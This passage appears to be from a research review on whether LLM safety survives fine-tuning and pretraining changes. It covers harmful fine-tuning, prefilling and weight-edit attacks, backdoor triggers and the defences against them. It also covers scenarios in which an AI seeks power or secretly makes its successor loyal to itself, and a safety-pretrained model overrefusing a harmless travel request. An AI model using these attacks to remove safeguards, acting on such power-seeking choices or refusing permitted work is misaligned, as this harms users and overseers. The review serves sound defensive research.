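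Flaws common in safety data may be another cause of weak refusals. Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular preference dataset, were unsafe, because the label only meant that an answer was the safer of two. They also found that 87.2% of the rejected answers in a dataset from Anthropic were safe, because people had rejected them for being unhelpful. The researchers removed these pairs before comparing the methods, so the gains from staged training do not come from cleaner data. A developer who used the datasets as published might get worse results than the researchers got with ordinary DPO.

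The experiment shows that preference training can affect later parts of an answer. It doesn't show that these effects survive further training, because none of the five attacks changes a model's weights.

### Limiting what a customer's training can change

The provider of a fine-tuning service can protect a model by controlling the training itself. Qi and colleagues' penalty on changes to a model's opening tokens, which largely stopped harmful examples from working, is a replacement for the usual training loss:

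L = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × dₜ), where dₜ = log π(yₜ | x, y before t) − log π_aligned(yₜ | x, y before t)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity dₜ starts at zero and measures how much more likely the model being trained is than the original to produce token t of the training answer. The constant βₜ sets how strictly the loss holds the model to its original behaviour at that position.

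The loss works by shrinking the updates. At each position, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by:

wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ × dₜ)

At the start, wₜ is 1 everywhere, so training proceeds as usual. If training then makes a token about 7.4 times more likely, dₜ is 2. With βₜ = 2, the weight falls to 0.04 and learning at that position nearly stops, while with βₜ = 0.1 it only falls to 0.90. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could still learn almost everything after the fifth token.

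The penalty also helped against identity-changing data. Ordinary training on this data raised the attack success rate to 79.5% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 83.6% for Gemma 1.1 7B, but training with the penalty raised it only to 8.1% and 9.1%. Customers with harmless data lost little performance on their tasks. When Llama was trained to summarise dialogues, its summaries were almost as good with the penalty as without it, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to only 3.2%, compared with 23.4% under ordinary training.

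The exception was mathematics, where Llama's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 41.7% with the ordinary loss but only to 37.4% with the penalty, so the penalty removed about a quarter of the improvement. It also had little safety to preserve, since ordinary training on this data had raised the attack success rate only to 3.3%. Gemma's accuracy on the same task was no lower with the penalty than without it. The attacks in these tests predate the penalty, so the tests do not measure how it would perform against data written to get around it.

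### Adding or removing training examples

Providers can also change the fine-tuning data instead of the loss. In 2023, mixing refusals into a customer's data reduced the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but later results are less consistent. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with several kinds of screening in *GradShield*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 examples that damage safety. The table gives the ASR.

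| Defence | Openly harmful examples | Identity-changing examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 53% |
| Added safety examples | 93% | 8% |
| Added safety examples with a hidden trigger | 84% | 11% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

Adding safety examples did little against openly harmful data but worked well against identity-changing data, while the opposite was true of Llama Guard. A provider who tested either defence on only one kind of data could badly misjudge it.

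GradShield, the researchers' own method, screens each example for its likely effect on the model instead of for harmful content. It starts from a simple measure of the model's inclination to refuse a harmful request:

S = score of "I" as the first token − score of "Sure" as the first token

For each training example, it then calculates the dot product of the gradient of the loss on that example and the gradient of S. Because training moves the weights against the loss gradient, a positive product means that learning the example would lower S and make the model less likely to refuse. GradShield removes the examples with the highest products. This resembles the gradient comparison that predicted which harmless examples would weaken safety, but it directly estimates an example's effect on refusal.

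GradShield needs only one harmful request to calculate S, and scoring a dataset takes about as long as one pass of training over it. The provider first trains on all of the customer's data and screens it only if the tuned model fails a safety test, so most honest customers would notice no difference. For heavily contaminated data, GradShield can repeat the screening with a stricter threshold. When half of the examples were harmful, a second round lowered the ASR from 26% to 1%, but when 90% were harmful, the ASR was still 25% after two rounds.

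The method depends on that safety test, which Hu and colleagues assume is accurate. They exclude hidden triggers and encoded data from their claims. A model like the GPT-3.5 Turbo version that misbehaved mainly when given a secret phrase could pass the test, and the provider would then never screen the data. S also uses only the first token, so it relies on refusal being shallow, which recovery training tries to correct.

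These defences are hard to compare across papers. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) found in *SafeTuneBed* that over 60% of 24 recent defences had used a combination of datasets that no other defence used. They ran three of the defences on Llama 2 7B Chat under common conditions and reported detailed comparisons for two. Lisa mixes safety data into the customer's training at intervals, while Vaccine hardens the model beforehand. When 30% of the data was harmful and the rest came from Alpaca, the ASR was 18.6% with Lisa and 38.5% with either Vaccine or no defence. On entirely harmless data, however, Lisa's ASR reached 39% on some tasks, while Vaccine and undefended training stayed between 12% and 25%. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Still, the results suggest that a defence that helps against attackers may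 make honest customers' models less safe.

### Checking an answer as the model writes it

A provider can also stop a weakened model's harmful answers without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues' Any-Depth Alignment relies on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Inserting this marker mid-answer can make the model refuse again. In one version, the system pauses at regular intervals, adds the marker to a copy of the conversation so far and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the original answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the answer.

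The other version runs the classifier on the model's internal state at the inserted marker and stops the answer if that state indicates harm. The table shows how often each method refused or stopped an answer by Gemma 2 9B after 500 harmful tokens. Each range covers four sets of requests.

| Method | Refused or stopped |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0%–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47.0%–61.3% |
| Inserted marker, model continues | 79.2%–93.6% |
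| Inserted marker, classifier | 99.7%–100% |

The classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of answers to harmless requests that contained alarming words, and at most 1.8% on seven ordinary benchmarks. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate safety model took nearly half a second on a 10,000-token answer. However, the system can act only at checkpoints, so some harmful text may reach the user first.

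The classifier also caught over 99% of harmful answers after the models were fine-tuned on Alpaca for 1,000 steps, although 50 steps had been enough to destroy the effects of recovery training. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it caught about 90% for Gemma and nearly all for Llama 2. Fine-tuning had changed how readily the models wrote harmful answers much more than it had changed their internal representation of harm. But the system's safety then comes from the classifier rather than the model's alignment, and attacks designed to fool the classifier might succeed more often than these did.

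Both versions need an operator who controls how the model runs, and the classifier also needs access to the model's internal state. A company could use either version on its own servers, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone running an open-weight model could leave the check out.

### Protecting refusals after release

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning attacks after a model's release. They simulated such attacks during safety training and adjusted the weights so that the safeguards would still work afterwards.

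*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a re-evaluation by Qi and others, found that small changes to the test could defeat the defence, despite its promising early results. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that later attacks broke both this defence and a similar one called SEAM while preserving the models' abilities.

Defences against direct edits to the weights have also often failed. *Fool's Gold* cites one that trains a model against a simulated edit. In that defence's own evaluation, 49% to 68% of attempts using variants of the edit still succeeded. Another defence misleads the attacker about which part of the network controls refusal, but attackers who estimated this again on the defended model succeeded 65% of the time. Attacks also succeeded against the hardened models in *TamperBench*.

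A failed attack is weak evidence for a defence, because the attack may have been poor. *Fool's Gold* therefore reruns each attack on the defended model instead of reusing one developed on the original. Before looking at the defence's results, it checks that the attack has removed the refusals and left a coherent model that gives detailed harmful answers. If the attack fails these checks, the paper does not count the failure as evidence for the defence and continues searching for a stronger attack.

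### Making the answers unreliable

*Fool's Gold*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make what they get untrustworthy. The defended model should behave normally until someone edits out its refusals, and then give fluent answers with a serious mistake in them. The first stage of training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 × L_KL

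L_decoy rewards flawed answers to hazardous requests, but only under a simulated attack. L_refuse preserves refusals in the unattacked model, and L_KL keeps that model's harmless answers close to the original model's. A second stage, also under the simulated attack, uses preference training to favour flawed answers over usable ones.

Russinovich tested the effect of the simulation by training Qwen3 14B to produce a meaningless marker phrase, either with the simulated attack in effect or without it. The model trained with the simulation produced the phrase in 0.55% of its answers before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. The model trained without it produced the phrase in 78.31% of its answers before the attack and 0.14% afterwards. Fine-tuning can therefore make a behaviour depend on the same change that removes refusals.

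Russinovich applied the full method to eight models, using chemical and biological requests, and seven met the criteria he had set in advance. After the attack, a judge model found a fatal flaw, one that would make the procedure fail as written, in 51% to 90% of these seven models' answers. The table shows the results for four of them. Its last column gives the share of 24 requests for which combining many sampled answers produced a fully usable procedure.

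| Model | Flawed answers, undefended | Flawed answers, defended | Usable after combining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 18.6% | 89.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8% | 85.7% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% | No valid measurement |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13.0% | 50.8% | 62.5% |

Half of the defended Qwen3.5 27B model's answers were flawed. An attacker could still recover a usable procedure for most requests, because correct details recurred across the answers while the errors varied. A high rate of flawed answers alone therefore doesn't show that a model protects the information.

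The usual measures of attack success would show little or no effect from this defence because they don't check whether answers are correct. A classifier that only checks whether a model complies would rate the attacks as about 100% successful. On StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, Qwen3 14B scored 0.74 after the attack with the defence and 0.79 without it.

The defence held up fairly well when Russinovich attacked Qwen3 14B with reinforcement learning. Training that rewarded compliance removed the refusals, but 53% to 63% of the answers to new requests were still flawed, compared with under 10% for an undefended model. The reward did not separate correct answers from plausible wrong ones, so it did not discourage mistakes. An attacker can easily recognise a refusal and train against it, but needs to know the right answer to train against a subtle error. As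 with hidden backdoors, behaviour added by fine-tuning seems to last longer when the next person to train the model cannot tell what to remove.

An attacker with a good independent source of hazardous information can undo much of the defence by fine-tuning the model further. Fine-tuning on harmless data cut the share of flawed answers from 83% to 42%, but the share of critical details the model got right stayed at about 16%. Its answers had become vaguer, not more accurate. Fine-tuning on hazardous answers from another model raised the share of correct details to 38%, still below the 53% of an undefended model that had only lost its refusals.

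The method also has to be in place from a model's first release, because anyone who can download an undefended copy can use that instead. It does nothing against ordinary jailbreaks, since the false answers appear only after someone has changed the weights. And it could harm people who download a modified model without knowing about the defence. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs were rated as possibly increasing the danger, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Russinovich concludes that developers would need to make the false answers fail safely before releasing a model that uses the method.

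## Does refusal taught during pretraining survive later fine-tuning?

In small models, refusal taught during pretraining seems to survive harmless fine-tuning better than refusal taught only afterwards. Harmful fine-tuning still removes it if the attacker also controls how the model runs. Most of the evidence comes from three studies of 1.7-billion-parameter models, and their comparisons usually change more than one thing at a time.

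### An early result on toxicity

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested the general idea on models with 124 million parameters. A classifier scored every sentence in the corpus for toxicity, and the researchers put one of two markers before each sentence, depending on its score. The trained model starts from the marker for acceptable text when it writes. It has therefore learned from offensive sentences, but has also learned to distinguish them from the kind it should produce.

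Text from an ordinarily pretrained model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0011 for the model trained with markers from the start. Models that were pretrained ordinarily and saw the markers only in a later stage of 330 million or 1.6 billion tokens remained much more toxic than the model that had them throughout. However, they also saw fewer marked sentences, since the full corpus had 3.3 billion tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting early.

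*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later account of the same work, reports that on the toxicity task, a method that directly penalises toxic text held up better against adversarial prompts than the markers did. The other tasks were to avoid revealing personal information and to write tidy code, so none of the three tasks involved refusing a request.

### Rewriting the corpus

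In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to refusal. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks, and released the safest one as SafeLM. They first scored the web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers and used the higher score, because they would rather mislabel some harmless text than miss harmful text.

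A language model then rewrote the documents that had scored from 1 to 3, keeping the facts and adding context. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures.

The researchers turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They varied the speakers' names and roles. They also turned the dialogues into "moral education" articles about why the conduct is wrong.

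Finally, they inserted a special tag into harmful passages, at random positions making up 5% of the text, and never into safe ones. The tag is useful only with a matching method of generating answers, called Safe Beam Search, which keeps several unfinished answers at once. At each step it extends them, estimates how likely the tag is to be the next token in each, and discards the half where the tag is most likely. It then keeps the most probable of the remaining answers. The search is part of the software that runs the model, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

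### What harmless fine-tuning reveals

Before any post-training, the standard model complied with 44% of a set of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model with 11%. After similar fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and refusals, all models had attack success rates close to zero.

Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests, by pretraining corpus.

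| Pretraining corpus | ASR after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Original data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Removing the harmful documents did not help. The researchers suggest that a model never exposed to harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This agrees with Casper and colleagues' view that filtering does little to make models refuse harmful requests.

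In Maini and colleagues' figures, the rewritten documents lowered the attack success rate the most, by 10.2 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 5.1 for moral education, although they credit moral education with the largest gain. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the texts were added, because each kind could only prevent failures that remained after the earlier ones.

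The smaller changes in the ablation may be partly noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety scores vary a surprising amount after even trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. The ablation appears to use one trained model per corpus, so the five-point rise from using only safe documents could be due to chance. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% is harder to attribute to chance.

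The mathematics data also damaged the standard model unusually badly. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the ASR of Llama 2 7B Chat only to 3.3%, although *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses in two other ordinary models after training on GSM8K. If the small model's fine-tuned refusals were weaker than those of a well-trained commercial model, the experiment would exaggerate how much a developer would gain from changing the corpus.

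### Adding the tags early or late

When the tags were added as well, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics fell to 8.4%. More than a third of the total improvement over the standard model therefore came from the tags and, apparently, the special decoding.

A model pretrained with the tags had an ASR of about 8% after fine-tuning on mathematics, compared with about 30% for a model that had standard pretraining and the tags only in fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning with the tags does not eliminate unsafe behaviour acquired in pretraining.

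The two models probably differed in more than when the tags were added. If "standard pretraining" means the original data, the second model also lacked the rewritten documents, refusal dialogues and moral education, which had lowered the ASR to 20.0% without any tags. In that case, adding tags in fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 38.8% to about 30%, a drop of about 9 percentage points, and adding them in pretraining lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%, a drop of about 12. Adding tags in pretraining still looks better in proportion, since it prevented about 60% of the remaining successful attacks, while adding them in fine-tuning prevented less than a quarter. But the advantage is much smaller than comparing 8% with 30% suggests.

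### When to introduce safety text

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), most of them from the same team, varied when the interventions began. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with only safe documents. They switched to the corpus with rewritten text, refusals and moral education after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never switched, which they call a start at 100%. They trained versions with and without the tags. The table shows which start was safest.

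| Test | Ordinary decoding | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Automatically optimised jailbreaks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The point in pretraining at which safety training began made the clearest difference after the models were fine-tuned on mathematics. Training on safe documents throughout produced the least safe base model under ordinary decoding, consistent with the earlier ablation. Against optimised jailbreaks, the timing helped only when combined with Safe Beam Search, so an attacker who can choose the decoding method could remove that protection.

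Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may integrate safety text better once it has learned the basics of language, but that the tags may need as much reinforcement as possible to become a reliable signal. They also trained simple classifiers to tell safe text from harmful text using the models' internal activations. These classifiers worked better the earlier the safety text started, especially with tags, but the earliest start did not give the safest answers under ordinary decoding. As with the fine-tuned models in Guo and colleagues' work, a model can represent harm clearly without using that information to answer safely.

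Models that started training on the altered corpus earlier also saw more safety text. They trained on it for 600, 480, 240 or 0 billion tokens, so the experiment changed the amount and the timing together. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter because more of the altered corpus did not consistently make a model safer. That result shows that more is not always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best, regardless of timing.

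The models showed no obvious loss of ability. Their average scores on seven standard tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model with the earliest start scored highest. With ordinary decoding, starting at 0% or 20% made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

### The same text in a different order

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a model with about a billion parameters that had been partly pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on the same amount of additional text, 500 million tokens of a single kind. One copy received ordinary web pages. Another received safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. They then fine-tuned all six copies in the same way, using data that included examples of refusal.

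At this stage, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers next applied the same preference training to all of them, using a popular dataset of general conversations with no intent to weaken safety. They measured the loss as:

erosion = refusal rate before preference training − refusal rate after it

Erosion was 32.2 percentage points for the copy trained on web pages and 24.0 for the copy trained on safety text. The gap of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of 0.9 across three runs. The gap was largest on unsafe prompts from XSTest, where the losses were 51.9 and 35.7 points. The safety text reduced the erosion, but the model still lost much of its refusal in ordinary post-training, before any attack.

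Protection came from text that showed harmful requests and bad answers along with the reasons for rejecting them, similar to the material that helped SafeLM. Filtered web pages, mathematics and synthetic educational text gave little or no protection. The same was true of normative text, such as published rules for how AI models should behave and discussions of alignment.

To test whether order mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The protection depended on the safety text coming last. This is consistent with the results of Sam and colleagues, because every run of theirs that used the altered corpus kept using it until the end of pretraining.

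Elasticity does not readily explain this result, because the amount of safety text was equal and its position made the difference. Safety text early in pretraining may lose some of its effect because so much other training follows it.

The protection also nearly disappeared when the last stage used only a few hundredths of a percent as many tokens as the preceding training. In the main experiment, the last stage used 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen. For a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion. If the protection depends on this percentage, a developer would need far more safety text than fine-tuning normally uses, though still less than the 100 billion rewritten tokens in Maini and colleagues' corpus.

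### Teaching a model to check itself

The corpora described so far teach a model how to treat harmful subjects. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues also try to teach a model to notice when its own text has become harmful. They argue that safe data alone may not be enough, partly because models in their synthetic test learned unsafe behaviour from safe examples.

Safety Reflection Pretraining inserts short safety verdicts into the pretraining corpus. The researchers split each document at sentence boundaries into segments of up to, for example, 100 words. A small classifier judges each segment "safe" or "unsafe", and they write the verdict directly after the segment. An unsafe verdict also includes a category, such as violence, and they add an end-of-text marker after it so that the model learns to stop there.

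They treat the fine-tuning data in almost the same way. Each example answer begins with a verdict on the user's request and includes a verdict after every segment. The trained model therefore classifies the request, writes a passage, classifies that passage, and stops if the passage is classified as unsafe. These verdicts always refer to the preceding text and work with ordinary decoding, whereas the tags in SafeLM's corpus could come before or after the harmful words they marked and needed special decoding.

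Regular verdicts should counter the token-depth problem, since the model has to reconsider throughout the answer. More frequent verdicts helped in a test on models with 360 million parameters. Prefilling produced unsafe answers 21.2% of the time with segments of up to 100 words, 27.0% with up to 200 and 39.4% with up to 300. But the rate fell to 33.0% with segments of up to 1,000 words.

The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Li and colleagues compared a model given the verdicts at both stages with models given them at one stage or not at all. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model classified as unsafe. Both jailbreak sets used automatically optimised text, but on different collections of harmful requests.

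| Verdicts taught in | Prefilling | Jailbreaks, DirectHarm4 | Jailbreaks, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Teaching the verdicts only in pretraining gave no protection. The model had trained on them throughout 100 billion tokens, but fine-tuning on ordinary answers without verdicts made them useless. Early and repeated training on a behaviour is therefore not enough to make it durable. Li and colleagues explain that pretraining and fine-tuning data are very different, so the behaviour needs matching post-training to carry over.

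Most of the protection came from post-training, which lowered the success rate of prefilling from 64.2% to 17.7%. Teaching verdicts in pretraining as well cut the remaining rate by more than half. The model trained at both stages was better at recognising harm and less likely to omit a verdict than the model that learned verdicts only in post-training. In a separate test, it identified 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% for the other model, although slightly more of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong.

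The prefilling test used only the first 20 characters of each harmful answer, while some tests of recovery training used hundreds of tokens. It therefore doesn't show how the model would respond to a long harmful opening that contains no verdicts.

### Fine-tuning with and without the provider's help

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on GSM8K and, separately, on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They assume a closed model, whose provider controls both the fine-tuning service and how the model runs afterwards.

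The provider in this test takes two precautions. For every model, it mixes a small number of examples, such as 30, from the model's original fine-tuning data into the customer's data. For the reflection model only, it also changes the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each message, after training so that every answer has to begin with a verdict.

With these precautions, the reflection model complied with none of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics and with 7.00% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The harmful examples raised the ASRs of the standard model and SafeLM above 75%, and SafeLM's ASR still exceeded 60% with Safe Beam Search. The safety SafeLM learned in pretraining therefore gives little protection against someone who tries to remove it. This is consistent with the results of Maini and colleagues, whose fine-tuning test used harmless data.

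The reflection model did much worse when the researchers removed both precautions:

| Fine-tuning data | ASR with both precautions | ASR without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mathematics | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful examples | 7.00% | 79.50% |

Neither precaution applies to an attacker who holds the weights. Against such an attacker, refusal taught during pretraining failed almost as completely as refusal taught by ordinary fine-tuning. The 20.75% also matters to honest users of open-weight models, who could weaken the reflection model by training it on mathematics without knowing to preserve the verdicts.

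The model fails because it stops giving verdicts. If the new training examples contain no verdicts, it learns to answer without them, and the instruction to stop after an unsafe verdict never takes effect. The changed template prevents this by starting the verdict for the model. Li and colleagues removed the two precautions together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The template, which is part of the provider's system rather than the model's alignment, might provide most of the protection by itself.

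The researchers tried a richer kind of reflection, adding a short hint after each verdict about how the next passage would follow from the last. Prefilling then succeeded only 0.3% of the time, but fine-tuning on mathematics without verdicts raised the ASR from zero to 33.50%, higher than for the simpler method. As with recovery training, strong resistance to prefilling did not imply resistance to fine-tuning.

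Pretraining did make a difference while the provider kept control of the training. Fine-tuning on mathematics could not show this, because the models stayed robust whether they had learned the verdicts at both stages or only in post-training. As the amount of harmful fine-tuning grew, however, the models taught only in post-training quickly lost the habit, while those taught at both stages kept it longer. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining can make a refusal mechanism harder to remove by harmful fine-tuning. It applies to fine-tuning services, where the provider can limit and supplement customers' training.

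### Small models and extra safety text

Li and colleagues repeated their comparison with models of 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. Combining both stages gave the best resistance to prefilling and jailbreaks at every size. But the models that learned verdicts only in post-training became much better at recognising harm as they grew, so the gap might be small in a model a hundred times larger. Even the 4-billion-parameter model is tiny by commercial standards. The SafeLM version with refusals and moral education was also weak, solving only 4.7% of GSM8K problems before the mathematics training.

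The strength of post-training also matters. Li and colleagues used a random half of their fine-tuning data because a heavier stage could have obscured the effects of pretraining. That makes sense in an experiment about pretraining, but commercial developers do much more post-training, which might either teach the same refusals without help from the pretraining corpus or erase more of what the model learned from it.

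A more basic problem is that the safety-pretrained models nearly always saw more safety text than the models they were compared with. The model that learned verdicts at both stages saw them throughout the pretraining corpus, while the comparison model saw them only in a much smaller fine-tuning set. This may not matter to a developer choosing between the two, since pretraining is the natural place for a corpus of that size. But we can't tell from the results whether safety text works better in pretraining or would work as well in a very long fine-tuning stage. A better test would give two models the same safety text, one during pretraining and one afterwards, and then fine-tune both without a provider's precautions.

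The comparison between SafeLM and the reflection model is even less controlled, because SafeLM had about six times as many pretraining tokens and different post-training. Maini and colleagues found that SafeLM refused no more harmless requests than a standard model, but Li and colleagues found serious overrefusal. It followed precise instructions only 13.1% of the time, versus 28.1% for the reflection model. In one case, it refused to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style on the ground that this was culturally inappropriate.

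Similar tests of similar models gave very different results. On the harmful prompts that Maini and colleagues wrote for base models, their standard model had an ASR of 44%. Li and colleagues report 9.9% on the same benchmark for their own standard model, slightly below the 11% that Maini and colleagues report with safety pretraining. Differences in training data or judging could explain this, so rates from the two studies are hard to compare.

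No outside group appears to have repeated any of the three studies by pretraining the models again. The Maini and Sam teams share many members and used the same altered documents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Li and colleagues tested the released SafeLM under attack, with discouraging results. Prefilling succeeded 60.9% of the time on SafeLM and 64.2% on their standard model, and SafeLM was slightly less resistant than the standard model to one of the two sets of optimised jailbreaks.

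Lu and colleagues provide the closest thing to independent support. They used a different model, different safety text and a different kind of later training, and saw the same protective effect in a second family of models. They also saw it when they replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task. Because all of that later training was benign, their results support the claim that safety text in pretraining slows accidental damage, but don't show whether it slows a deliberate attack.

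## Do dispositions learned in pretraining outlast later training?

A disposition learned in pretraining can survive ordinary post-training, at least in a small model answering multiple-choice questions. In a larger model, the effect mostly vanished on more realistic tests. In another experiment, 164 opposing examples outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier training. Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data has also made models misaligned regardless of how they were pretrained.

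### Learning how an AI behaves

A base model can continue a text in almost anyone's voice. When the prompt describes it as an AI assistant, it predicts what an AI assistant would do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call a model's tendency towards aligned or misaligned actions in this role its alignment prior. They suspected that a model might learn that AI systems misbehave, and then act accordingly, because pretraining corpora contain science fiction about hostile machines and research on deceptive models.

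They tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received the unfiltered corpus. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligences, 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more models received the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In the negative documents the AI acts badly, and in the positive ones it acts well and the text explains why it rejected the alternative.

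The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always brings something useful for almost any goal, such as power or survival. The researchers based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and generated roughly 2,800 positive and 2,800 negative documents for each. They based the other 1,503 on a textbook and wrote no matching documents, to see whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. After post-training, the models were given a system prompt that described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

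| Pretraining corpus | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Negative documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Positive documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Among the base models, adding positive documents worked much better than removing text about AI, and the benefit carried over to the textbook questions. The negative documents had only a small effect on the article questions and none on the others. After post-training, the models trained on positive documents averaged two to four points lower than the unfiltered model on seven tests of general ability.

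### What post-training leaves in place

All four models went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. The share of the positive documents' original benefit that remained afterwards is:

(33.5 − 9.3) / (44.7 − 9.2) ≈ 68%

The fraction is the gap between the unfiltered and positive models after post-training, divided by the gap before it. The calculation is rough because the researchers used different prompts for base and post-trained models, but a gap of 24 points after identical post-training is large.

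The result for the negative documents is harder to explain. The model trained on them throughout pretraining was considerably safer after post-training than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added negative documents only in midtraining, the misalignment rate after post-training was 42.3%, well above the unfiltered model's 33.5%. They also have no clear explanation for why the model with negative documents throughout became less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still training on more of them. They trained only one model per corpus, so chance may have affected the results.

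They also trained some models on the positive documents only in midtraining, and others only in a short extra stage afterwards.

| When the positive documents were added | Tokens of positive documents | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
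| Extra stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. Late documents changed the base model most, but post-training also undid more of their effect. The model with the extra stage chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time before post-training and 15.2% of the time afterward, without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues think this happened because their post-training data trained models to refuse misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, but included little about deception or power-seeking.

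A low score on this test doesn't require special pretraining. With the same system prompt, OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 7.7% of the time, slightly less than the positive model. OLMo 3 7B, whose post-training recipe the researchers largely copied, scored 13.3%. Both models are more capable than the ones in the experiment, so better general training might have achieved much of what the documents did.

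The effect also seems fairly narrow. The positive documents made little difference to broad traits such as agreeableness. In base models, they lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test, but post-training removed most of the differences between models.

### Does benign fine-tuning bring the old disposition back?

If fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, as the elasticity theory holds, further training on harmless data should gradually expose the alignment prior. *Alignment Pretraining* initially reported this. After fine-tuning on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems, the unfiltered and negative models returned to roughly the misalignment rates they had before post-training, while the positive model became more aligned. This would have been a strong argument for aligning models in pretraining,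 because a model that lost its post-training would still behave well.

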